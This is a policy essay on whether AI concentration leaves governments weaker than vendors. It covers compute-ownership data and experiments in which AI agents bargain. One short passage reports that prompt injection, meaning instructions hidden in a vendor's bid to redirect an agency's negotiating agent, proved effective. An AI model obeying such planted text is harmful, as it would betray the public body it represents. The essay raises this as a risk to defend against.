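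Some uses of AI also avoid these delays. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, concedes that an attacker can do harm without slow organisational change. The same may be true of a company that floods a public consultation with comments written by AI agents, since the company has to change very little, while the government agency has to find a new way of reading the comments. Kapoor and colleagues call for serious reform of institutions. Without that reform, slow institutions are as much a reason to fear corporate AI as a reason for calm.

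### Widely available agents could narrow the gap

Seb Krier's case for bargaining through agents relies on a similar fall in costs. Krier points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anybody else's, and expects legal help that now costs $10,000 to cost pennies. This would weaken the first premise. Once everyone has a capable agent, people could also form large coalitions, which could weaken the third premise, that the side with better agents gets better terms.

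Krier would supplement the market by having governments or charities guarantee everyone a baseline agent, much as courts provide public defenders to people who cannot afford a lawyer. His proposed agent vouchers, modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, would pay for important uses, such as healthcare choices and democratic decisions, but not for minor ones such as parking disputes. Alternatively, everyone could receive a basic allowance of compute to use as they liked, so that officials would not have to decide which uses matter. Krier suggests combining the two.

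Sharp and colleagues discuss a related idea, universal basic agency. The idea is that access to an AI agent is what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever their aims in life, and that everyone is therefore entitled to it. The guaranteed agent would have to be good enough to be useful, even if other people had better ones. They leave open how good that is, and whether the government should offer its own agent or subsidise private ones.

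*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes to offset differences in quality between agents instead. In a specially designed market, every person's agent would start with the same budget. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined a fair distribution of goods as the result of an auction in which all bidders have equal means. Somebody who cared a lot about a shared resource could then outbid a richer person who cared less. But equal budgets do not guarantee equal results, because an agent that misunderstands its user will bid badly. The market's rules also would not bind a supplier that negotiates outside it.

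Companies can also refuse to deal with other people's agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, share much of Krier's optimism. They think agents could challenge unfair charges, organise joint complaints and make it easier to leave a platform. But many platforms ban automated access in their terms of service. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a US court has issued a preliminary injunction that suggests agents may need the platform's permission as well as the user's. The city's agent might be able to copy all its permit records to a rival system in a week, but the current supplier could lock it out. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be allowed to send an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent specific harms.

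Some conflicts would remain however well the agents bargained. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses an economic model to examine a proposal to give every worker a bargaining agent. In the model, a firm that automates too much harms other firms through the market for their products. A worker's agent can bargain only with that worker's employer, so it cannot prevent this harm. The firms would have to make a deal among themselves, which would fall apart because so many firms are involved. Public bodies could face a similar problem if each made a good deal for itself but together they came to depend on one supplier.

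There is little practical evidence yet. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, inspired partly by Krier's essay, in which agents introduce people at a gathering, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions, tasks very different from competing over a city's budget.

Krier's plan also needs an honest and capable state, with courts that enforce the agents' contracts. Krier acknowledges that rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later, since nobody can enforce a contract against them. He proposes making deals public and having AI audit spending and look for signs of regulatory capture. But the government would have to choose to do this, and one that companies had already captured would have little reason to.

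The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in their 2025 essay *AI in Government* that people should separate the technology from the companies that sell it. They warn that those who reject AI because they dislike its owners risk "unilateral disarmament". They suggest that agencies could use AI to translate public services into more languages, help immigration judges with paperwork and do a first review of disability claims. About 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on such claims.

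However, the essay's main example is a warning about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for a time and which planned to use an AI tool to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier blames the aims of the people in charge, not the technology, and calls for better leaders, public disclosure and independent inspectors with legal backing. One reader asked how he planned to separate the technology from the people who own it, a question the essay does not really answer. Its safeguards would restrain officials who misuse AI, but they would not help an agency that is bargaining with the company that owns its only good model.

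### Government control could be more dangerous

Adam Thierer could accept all five premises and still oppose one of the main remedies, giving the government a stake in AI companies. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he objects to "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, and to "soft" versions such as public shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He sees competition as a way of discovering which ideas work. If the government were a part-owner, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which uses of AI were worthwhile, and he expects innovation and free speech to suffer. He does accept broad-based taxes and regulations that apply generally.

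Ball argues against a single, central regulator. He draws on public choice economics, which treats regulators as people with their own incentives. AI companies know far more about their systems than officials do, so officials tend to defer to them, even when nobody is corrupt. Ball is at least as worried about other lobbies whose incomes AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies. A powerful regulator would give them all one place to lobby. They might obtain a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

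Ball also disputes part of the fourth premise, that companies turn their gains into friendlier rules. He says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulations that would keep competitors out. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would join voluntarily, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

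Ball's argument about capture equally supports the fear of corporate AI. If companies can steer a regulator because they understand the technology better, they already have the kind of influence that the fourth premise describes. They would have the same advantage over a private certifier, which would also depend on developers choosing to join. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but competition between certifiers seems unlikely to remove the gap in knowledge.

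Advocates of public AI can reply to Thierer that most of them do not want what he attacks. The essay *Public AI* calls for public systems alongside commercial ones. An optional public model would add a competitor without requiring officials to choose which companies survive, although a heavily subsidised one could drive some private firms out.

Private ownership is also weak protection against a government that wants to misuse AI. DeepSeek is a private start-up, but Singh and Reuel cite reports that China's security services use its models for mass surveillance. The company also censors topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests to comply with Chinese rules. In the United States, Schneier writes, DOGE pressed civil servants to use Grok, a chatbot from Musk's own company. In both cases, citizens need legal limits on the government, whoever owns the model.

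Those limits can fail, and the warning about government AI is most persuasive when they do. Schneier reports that the Trump administration fired independent inspectors general and avoided or ignored transparency requirements, both of which he recommends as safeguards. A public AI system would be only as accountable as the government running it. Where courts and inspectors are weak, it would be reasonable to prefer several competing companies to one state system.

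### The questions of fact that divide these views

Part of the disagreement is about values. Two people could agree on every fact and still differ over whether they would rather trust officials they can vote out or companies they can stop buying from. Much of the rest depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **How concentrated is AI capability?** If cheap and open-weight models stay close to the frontier, public bodies can have agents nearly as good as those of companies, as Krier and Kapoor and colleagues hope. If the best models, or the compute to run them in large numbers, remain with a few firms, a guaranteed baseline agent may not be enough.
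2. **Do better agents win better bargains?** The fear of corporate AI assumes that they do, by a margin that matters. If the result depends mainly on what each side could do without a deal, a city should spend its money on finding another supplier before it spends anything on a cleverer negotiator.
3. **Does money become policy?** Companies with large gains from AI might be able to buy favourable rules, or rival lobbies and public opinion might stop them. The answer also affects how much the Commission's powers are worth, since a company that can influence the rules has less to fear from their enforcement.
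4. **Who has leverage when the government is the customer?** A government can threaten to exclude a supplier, but the threat is only as good as the government's ability to manage without that supplier. An agency that has built its daily work around one company's agents may find that it cannot.

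## How concentrated AI capability is, and whether the public sector is falling behind

Concentration of AI capability in a few firms is a separate problem from a lack of public capacity. If a hundred private firms owned equal shares of the world's AI chips, governments would still have no capacity of their own. Public agencies could also rent as much computing power as they wanted at a fair price, yet depend on five firms that owned nearly all the chips. The available figures suggest that both problems exist to some degree.

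### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent.

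Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, and then divides them among the buyers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows that the second step is indirect, because Nvidia discloses only that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that half among companies using financial analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what some of the companies spend on buildings and equipment. To add up different kinds of chip, it converts each into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s based on peak speed, which can be a poor guide to how well a chip does a particular job.

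The estimates count chips when the manufacturer delivers them, which may be months before anyone switches them on. They also put governments' chips in a large group called "Other", so the 71 percent figure shows how concentrated ownership is among companies but not how much the public sector owns.

Epoch left the first quarter of 2026 out of this calculation because the data were not final, and later evidence does not settle whether the hyperscalers' share is still rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Some of those chips may be going to outside buyers, since Broadcom had planned to sell to companies such as Anthropic.

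Most governments depend on foreign capacity too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The share reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research.

### The gap between private and public capacity

A separate dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*, lists individual machines and whether each belongs to the private or the public sector. In 2019, governments and universities ran many of the leading machines, and companies had 40 percent of the computing power. By 2025, companies had 80 percent. The largest known public machine in May 2025, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI.

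Public capacity grew throughout this period, by a factor of 1.8 a year. Private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7, so the ratio between them rose 1.5-fold each year:

2.7 ÷ 1.8 = 1.5, and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5

At these rates, public capacity would grow about 10-fold in four years and private capacity about 53-fold. If companies started with four times as much capacity as the public sector, they would end with about 20 times as much, and the public share would fall from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

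The shares suggest a slower change. If everything else is public, a rise from 40 percent private to 80 percent moves the ratio of private to public from 2:3 to 4:1. That is a sixfold increase in six years, which works out to about 1.35-fold a year, or a little over threefold in four years. Fivefold may therefore be too high, though the direction is the same.

The dataset also covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, according to a warning from Epoch cited by Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology website. If companies hide more of their machines than governments do, the true private share is higher than 80 percent. Secret military computers would lower it.

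The trend could break if private spending slowed, but that had not happened by autumn 2026. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. West (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. Investment across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's output, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it is not guaranteed to keep growing quickly after 2026.

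Governments could also spend more, but owning a leading machine would require an enormous budget. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if past growth continues, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power.

Joint projects could raise the recorded public share even if no government agency ever used the machines for public services. For example, Epoch's list of planned machines classes a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as "Public/Private". The Emirati firm G42 is to build it and run it with several American companies.

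### Who builds the leading models

A company can build a frontier model without owning many chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get only part of what their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of five leading developers was using in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Main source |
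|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but not all of them were running. The five developers had 38 percent of the roughly 16 million in use if installation takes three months, and about half of those in use if it takes six. The rest of the world's compute goes to uses such as smaller developers' models and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

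This share could grow quickly. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and expand a third faster than the total. They would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. They could not keep outgrowing the industry after that, so their growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make chips.

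Renting compute has evidently been enough to reach the frontier, but public bodies can't afford to rent at the scale required. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30 percent, and named the two companies as the most likely cause. Governments that rent their compute, as Ilves and colleagues advise, have to bid against both.

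All five developers in the table are American. Epoch chose to cover US firms first, but it also believes these five had the most compute of any developers in the world. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* gives a slightly different list of leading developers that adds Microsoft. Neither list includes a public body.

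Developers also compete hard for skilled staff, while Brookings found that the US government advertises few jobs that require AI expertise. In 2025, Meta offered top researchers very large pay packages, and Mark Zuckerberg promised that its laboratory would have "industry-leading levels of compute". This is only one company's example, but if researchers choose employers partly for their computing power, a public laboratory could match a company's salaries and still lose people to it.

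### Cheap models, open models and rival suppliers

Public bodies can still get a lot of capability for little money. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, somewhat faster than Ball's estimate of tenfold. In January 2025, getting 75 percent of the answers right on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. An agency's bill for a million such questions would have fallen from $300,000 to $400.

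Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer or a cloud company. Since January 2026, they have trailed by an average of four months on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The difference in score is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other measurements show open models lagging further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a visual reasoning test that uses photos of flat-pack furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with secret ones. A plausible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen. They are unlikely to have seen an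 agency's own casework, so eight to ten months may be the better estimate for government use.

The true gap may be even wider. Edwards and Emberson (2026) point out in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves. The comparison excludes these models, although their owners can use them.

How much a lag matters depends on the work. A caseworker who needs a letter in Vietnamese needs a model that translates well, and it doesn't matter if a company has a better one. In a contest, the other side's capability matters too. Suppose a city spends $100,000 a year on AI agents and the supplier of its permit software spends $1 million. If prices fall 13-fold, both can buy 13 times as much as before, but the supplier can still buy ten times as much as the city. Lower prices alone therefore don't close the gap, although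 the supplier's extra agents might be of little use, since near-identical agents produce overlapping work.

A lag in AI capability is clearly harmful in computer security. A city that checks its systems with the best open-weight model might find only the flaws that the leading models could find half a year ago, and an attacker with a current model could look for the ones it missed. The city could eliminate the lag by also renting a current closed model, unless the developer was holding back a better one.

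Open-weight models also catch up with frontier models in much less time than governments take to buy things. An agency that chose the best open-weight model on its release day, but had to budget for it 18 months ahead as US agencies do, would be about 22 months behind the frontier when it started using the model. Slow purchasing could therefore cause much of the gap between public and private users, and more compute would not fix that.

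The best models also keep improving while prices fall. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models permanently catching up. It predicts that coding will be the exception, because developers can train on plenty of public code and check the results automatically. Chips are also improving unevenly. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew almost twice as fast as its raw computing power. An agency with older machines may therefore be further behind in running agents than comparing peak speeds would suggest.

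Competition between the leading developers helps public buyers more directly. In 2026 developers offered discounts of up to 75 percent. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, called the competition "pretty ferocious" in August 2026. He cited the almost weekly release of new models and said the cost of building a competitive one seemed to be falling. He was more worried that companies with monopolies in chips, energy or construction could squeeze the developers that depend on them.

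Both signs of competition have weaknesses. Persuasion describes the discounts as a bet that most rivals will drop out and the survivors will collect monopoly profits, as happened in internet search. If that happens, a city that builds its services around today's prices will face much higher ones later. The rivals are also less independent than they look. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon own stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic and get much of the money they invest back as payment for cloud computing. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. An FTC staff report found that such deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace.

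### What a crash would do

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that if the AI boom ends in a bust like those in the railroad industry, dominant firms could absorb their rivals and become more powerful unless regulators act first. An earlier Brookings essay (2026) argues more broadly that the big technology companies grew rich on the openness of the internet, built a closed system on top of it and are now trying to do the same with AI.

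Railroads are a good precedent for the first half of this argument. The United States had three booms and busts in railroad building between 1869 and 1896, and spending peaked in the early 1870s at nearly 5 percent of national output, according to Fortune (2026). The industry consolidated after the financial panic of 1873. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

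A similar pattern in AI would depend on which companies ran out of money first. Google and Meta have large advertising businesses to support them, while OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend tens of billions of dollars on rented compute. If investors stopped funding OpenAI and Anthropic, the cloud companies that already own parts of them would be obvious buyers. But these cloud companies are less financially secure than they were. Their investments now consume most of their operating profits, and Persuasion puts the AI industry's new debt in 2026 at $570 billion. Companies that have borrowed too much to build data centres may be unable to afford acquisitions.

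Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre, is more hopeful. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, he describes a crash as an opening for reform and urges lawmakers to prepare for it now. Princeton CITP adds that open-weight models could outlast the companies that paid for them and become a basis for later innovation, if regulation supports this. The two views are compatible, since in both the outcome depends on whether governments have a plan ready.

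A crash could also move the two kinds of concentration in opposite directions. Private companies would build less, so the public share of compute might stop falling or even rise. But fewer companies might own the private share, and a city that wanted to switch suppliers would then have fewer options.

### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is the total compute available to public bodies, including what they rent. Epoch's data show who owns chips and how much compute five developers use, but they don't identify an agency that rents ten thousand chips from Amazon as a public user. The fall in public ownership would matter much less if the compute that public bodies own and rent together kept pace with private use for several years. If that total also fell behind, cheap models would be the public sector's main remaining way to keep up.

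Tests on real public work would show how good that defence is. Researchers could give the same unpublished tasks, such as checking a supplier's contract or applying benefit rules to a difficult case, to the models agencies use every day, the best open-weight models and the newest closed ones. Developers would also have to disclose how long they use a model internally before selling it, and agencies would have to record what they pay once introductory discounts end. Even then, a city that knew its agent was eight months behind its supplier's would not know how much money the delay costs, because that depends on whether the stronger agent gets the better deal.

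## Whether the stronger AI agent gets the better deal

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether stronger AI agents get better terms by having agents bargain with each other, mostly over prices. The stronger agent usually does better, but the size of its advantage varies a lot between experiments. None of the main experiments involved a public contract.

### What two negotiators divide

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price they would accept. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, which left a surplus of $10,000 to divide. Neither knew the other's limit, so each had to guess how far the other would move.

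Reservation prices depend largely on outside options. If the buyer could buy an equally good house next door for $228,000, the buyer's reservation price would fall to $228,000 and the surplus to $3,000.

The same reasoning applies to a public contract. Suppose a government agency values a service at $10 million a year and the vendor can provide it for $6 million. The surplus is $4 million, and an even split gives a price of $8 million. If the vendor's better agent moves 17 percentage points of the surplus to the vendor's side, the agency pays $680,000 more:

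0.17 × $4 million = $0.68 million

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured a shift of about this size when two models of unequal strength swapped sides.

Now suppose that another vendor offers an equivalent service for $7.5 million, including the cost of switching. The agency will no longer pay the first vendor more than that:

| | No alternative | Alternative at $7.5 million |
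|---|---|---|
| Most the agency will pay | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| Surplus | $4 million | $1.5 million |
| Price with an even split | $8 million | $6.75 million |
| Price after a 17-point shift to the vendor | $8.68 million | About $7 million |
| Price if the vendor takes the whole surplus | $10 million | $7.5 million |

With the alternative, the agency does better against a perfect negotiator than it would by splitting the surplus evenly without one. The vendor also gains less from its better agent, because 17 percent of the smaller surplus is only $255,000.

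### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The answers became instructions for that person's agent, which had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without human involvement.

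Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market was real, in that employees handed over the goods their agents had sold. All its agents used Opus, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees didn't know which market was real, or how the four differed, until after they had taken a survey.

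The same items were on sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare the prices different agents got for each one. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, each about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer both times. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

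The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A city could similarly be overpaying while its staff were happy with their agent, and it would have to compare its prices with those of other cities to find out.

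This was a pilot with volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the models. The sums were small, and the agents dealt with colleagues' agents rather than a rival firm's. Anthropic warns that the price differences may overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining, because Opus might also have been better at finding good opportunities. The results are in dollars, so they don't show what share of the surplus each side got.

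In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. Anthropic then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions to how well an agent negotiated.

However, the market fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A government agency's needs are harder to describe than a taste in books, because it has to weigh price against things like reliability and privacy. The agency might gain more by explaining those needs properly to its agent than by paying for a better model.

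### What a weaker agent costs

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, simulated much larger purchases. Nine models each played buyer and seller against all the others, bargaining over 50 products, from electronics to real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget was sometimes generous and sometimes too small for any sensible deal.

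Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of using a weaker agent. They started with negotiations in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested, then replaced one side's model with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models from Alibaba. The weaker buyers paid up to about 2 percent more. The weaker sellers received 9.5 percent less on average, and 14 percent less in the worst case. The percentages are of the sale price, which averaged about $1.4 million, so 2 percent was around $30,000. A seller's costs don't fall when it accepts a lower price, so its profit would have dropped by a larger percentage.

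The seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Public agencies are usually buyers, so an agency might gain less by upgrading its own agent than it would lose if a vendor upgraded. But the difference may have arisen because only the seller knew the cost in this experiment. In Project Deal, the effects for buyers and sellers were nearly equal.

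Weak agents also made mistakes that a competent official would avoid. The smaller Qwen model exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases, compared with about 2 percent for GPT-4.1. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after their agent revealed their budget when the seller's agent asked, despite instructions to keep it private, and the seller raised its price to match. Agents with more money also bargained less. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and differed by nearly 9 percentage points between some budget levels.

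Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) that he would "not at all" trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase. The models in this experiment are now old, and later results suggest that such mistakes come mostly from weak models.

### Model strength, patience and provider

Liang and Xu separated the skill of finding a good deal from the skill of getting most of its value. They ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60, but only the buyer knew whether demand would be around 80 units or around 40. The two took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

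More capable models created more value. The strongest tier captured 98.9 percent of the possible surplus and the weakest tier 91.0 percent. More capable models also agreed to fewer contracts that would lose money for one side. Such contracts came out of 19.2 percent of negotiations between models in the weakest tier, 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the top tier, although the agents had instructions to reject them. Nearly all of these failures came from two early models that do not reason before they answer. An agency can prevent this kind of loss cheaply with a program that checks the arithmetic of every offer before its agent accepts.

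The split of the surplus depended mostly on which side was more patient. Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value to each of them. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, a deal in the second round is worth 90 percent as much as in the first. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth 40 percent as much. In negotiations between two OpenAI models of different strength, the buyer got about 67 percent of the surplus when it was the patient side and about 26 percent when the seller was.

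The researchers' statistical analysis explained only 15 percent of the variation in how the surplus was divided. Patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation, and model strength for 8 percent. The analysis left out the model's provider, and much of the unexplained variation may be chance.

An agency can write any level of patience into its agent's instructions. In the experiment, the other side then learned that level and could take it as fact. A real vendor would look for signs of urgency, such as the date the agency's current contract expires. If the agency's benefits system will stop working on that date, the agency is in a hurry whatever its agent's instructions are. Extra patience can even lead to a worse deal. When delay did the buyer little harm, five of the nine models got better results as buyers if their instructions made them less patient than the buyer really was.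 An agency would therefore have to test its settings with the model it planned to use.

The companies' models also bargained differently. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. When the three companies' best models faced each other, Google's did best, with 67 percent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller. Alibaba's kept only 27 percent as a seller, although it was one of the most capable models in the experiment. Liang and Xu could not tell which part of the training caused these differences. A purchasing office would therefore need to test a negotiator against the models that vendors use, rather than choose one by its scores on general tests.

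The comparison between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini shows where the 17 points in the contract example come from. The numbers are the buyer's share of the surplus:

| Seller's model | Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 percent | 35.2 percent |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 percent | 41.9 percent |

The 17-point gap is the difference between 52.3 for a buyer whose model is better than the vendor's and 35.2 for a buyer whose model is worse, so it reflects a change in both sides' models. An agency chooses only its own model, which makes a smaller difference. If the vendor uses GPT-5.2, an agency that uses GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 loses 2.7 points, or $108,000 of a $4 million surplus. The vendor's choice can matter more. If the agency uses GPT-5.2, a vendor that upgrades from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gains 14.4 points, or $576,000. The $680,000 in the contract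 example is therefore a high estimate of what an agency would save by buying a better agent.

### The people who write the instructions

Two organisations that rent the same model can still get very different negotiators. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer. Liang and Xu, citing a later version of the paper, report 182,812 negotiations between the agents of 286 entrants.

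Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals. This helped them earn more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less of the value and dominant agents got more. An agency that needs a working service by a certain date might reasonably prefer the warm agent, since a failed negotiation could harm it more than paying a slightly high price.

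Prompt injection, or sending text that tricks the other side's agent into following new instructions, also proved effective. This is a serious risk for public bodies because their agents would have to read whatever documents vendors submitted, and a vendor could hide such instructions in a bid.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied how differences between the people who write agents' instructions affect the results. They kept the model the same and found that agents inherited and amplified the differences between their users, according to Liang and Xu's summary. An agency with few technical staff could therefore do worse than a vendor that used the same model.

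Project Deal seems to contradict this. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no significant effect on what they paid, or on what they earned once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices. The most likely explanation is that the employees put less effort into their instructions. They gave a few preferences in a short interview, while the competition's entrants had days to test and refine their instructions, with prizes for the best. A vendor that negotiates hundreds of similar contracts can afford to refine its instructions this way, but a city that renews its permit software every few years can't. A group of cities could close much of this gap by paying once for a well-tested set of instructions and sharing it.

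### Agents that fail to use their leverage

A good outside option lowers the price only if the negotiator uses it. Shah and colleagues first had four small OpenAI models each negotiate the house sale with a copy of itself. They then repeated the sale in six versions, varying the strength of the outside option and the amount of time pressure for one or both sides.

These differences had little effect on the prices the models agreed to. Given details about the house, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum, in all six versions. GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000, the buyer's maximum, even when the buyer had the stronger position. Human negotiators in the original sale, where neither side had an advantage, typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000.

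In the contract example, an agent like these might agree to pay $8.68 million even though its instructions included the rival's $7.5 million offer. The agency could prevent this by forbidding the agent from accepting anything above $7.5 million, but an official would have to set that limit.

Shah and colleagues also concluded that better models do not negotiate better, but their evidence is weak because they tested only small models. Stronger models did get better terms in Project Deal and the simulated purchases, which covered a wider range of models.

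In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce studied a different kind of leverage, knowledge of what the other side wants. They had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each agent had its own priorities, and some also received a ranked list of the other side's. A clever seller with such a list would offer the buyer the warranty they cared about and ask for a higher price in return.

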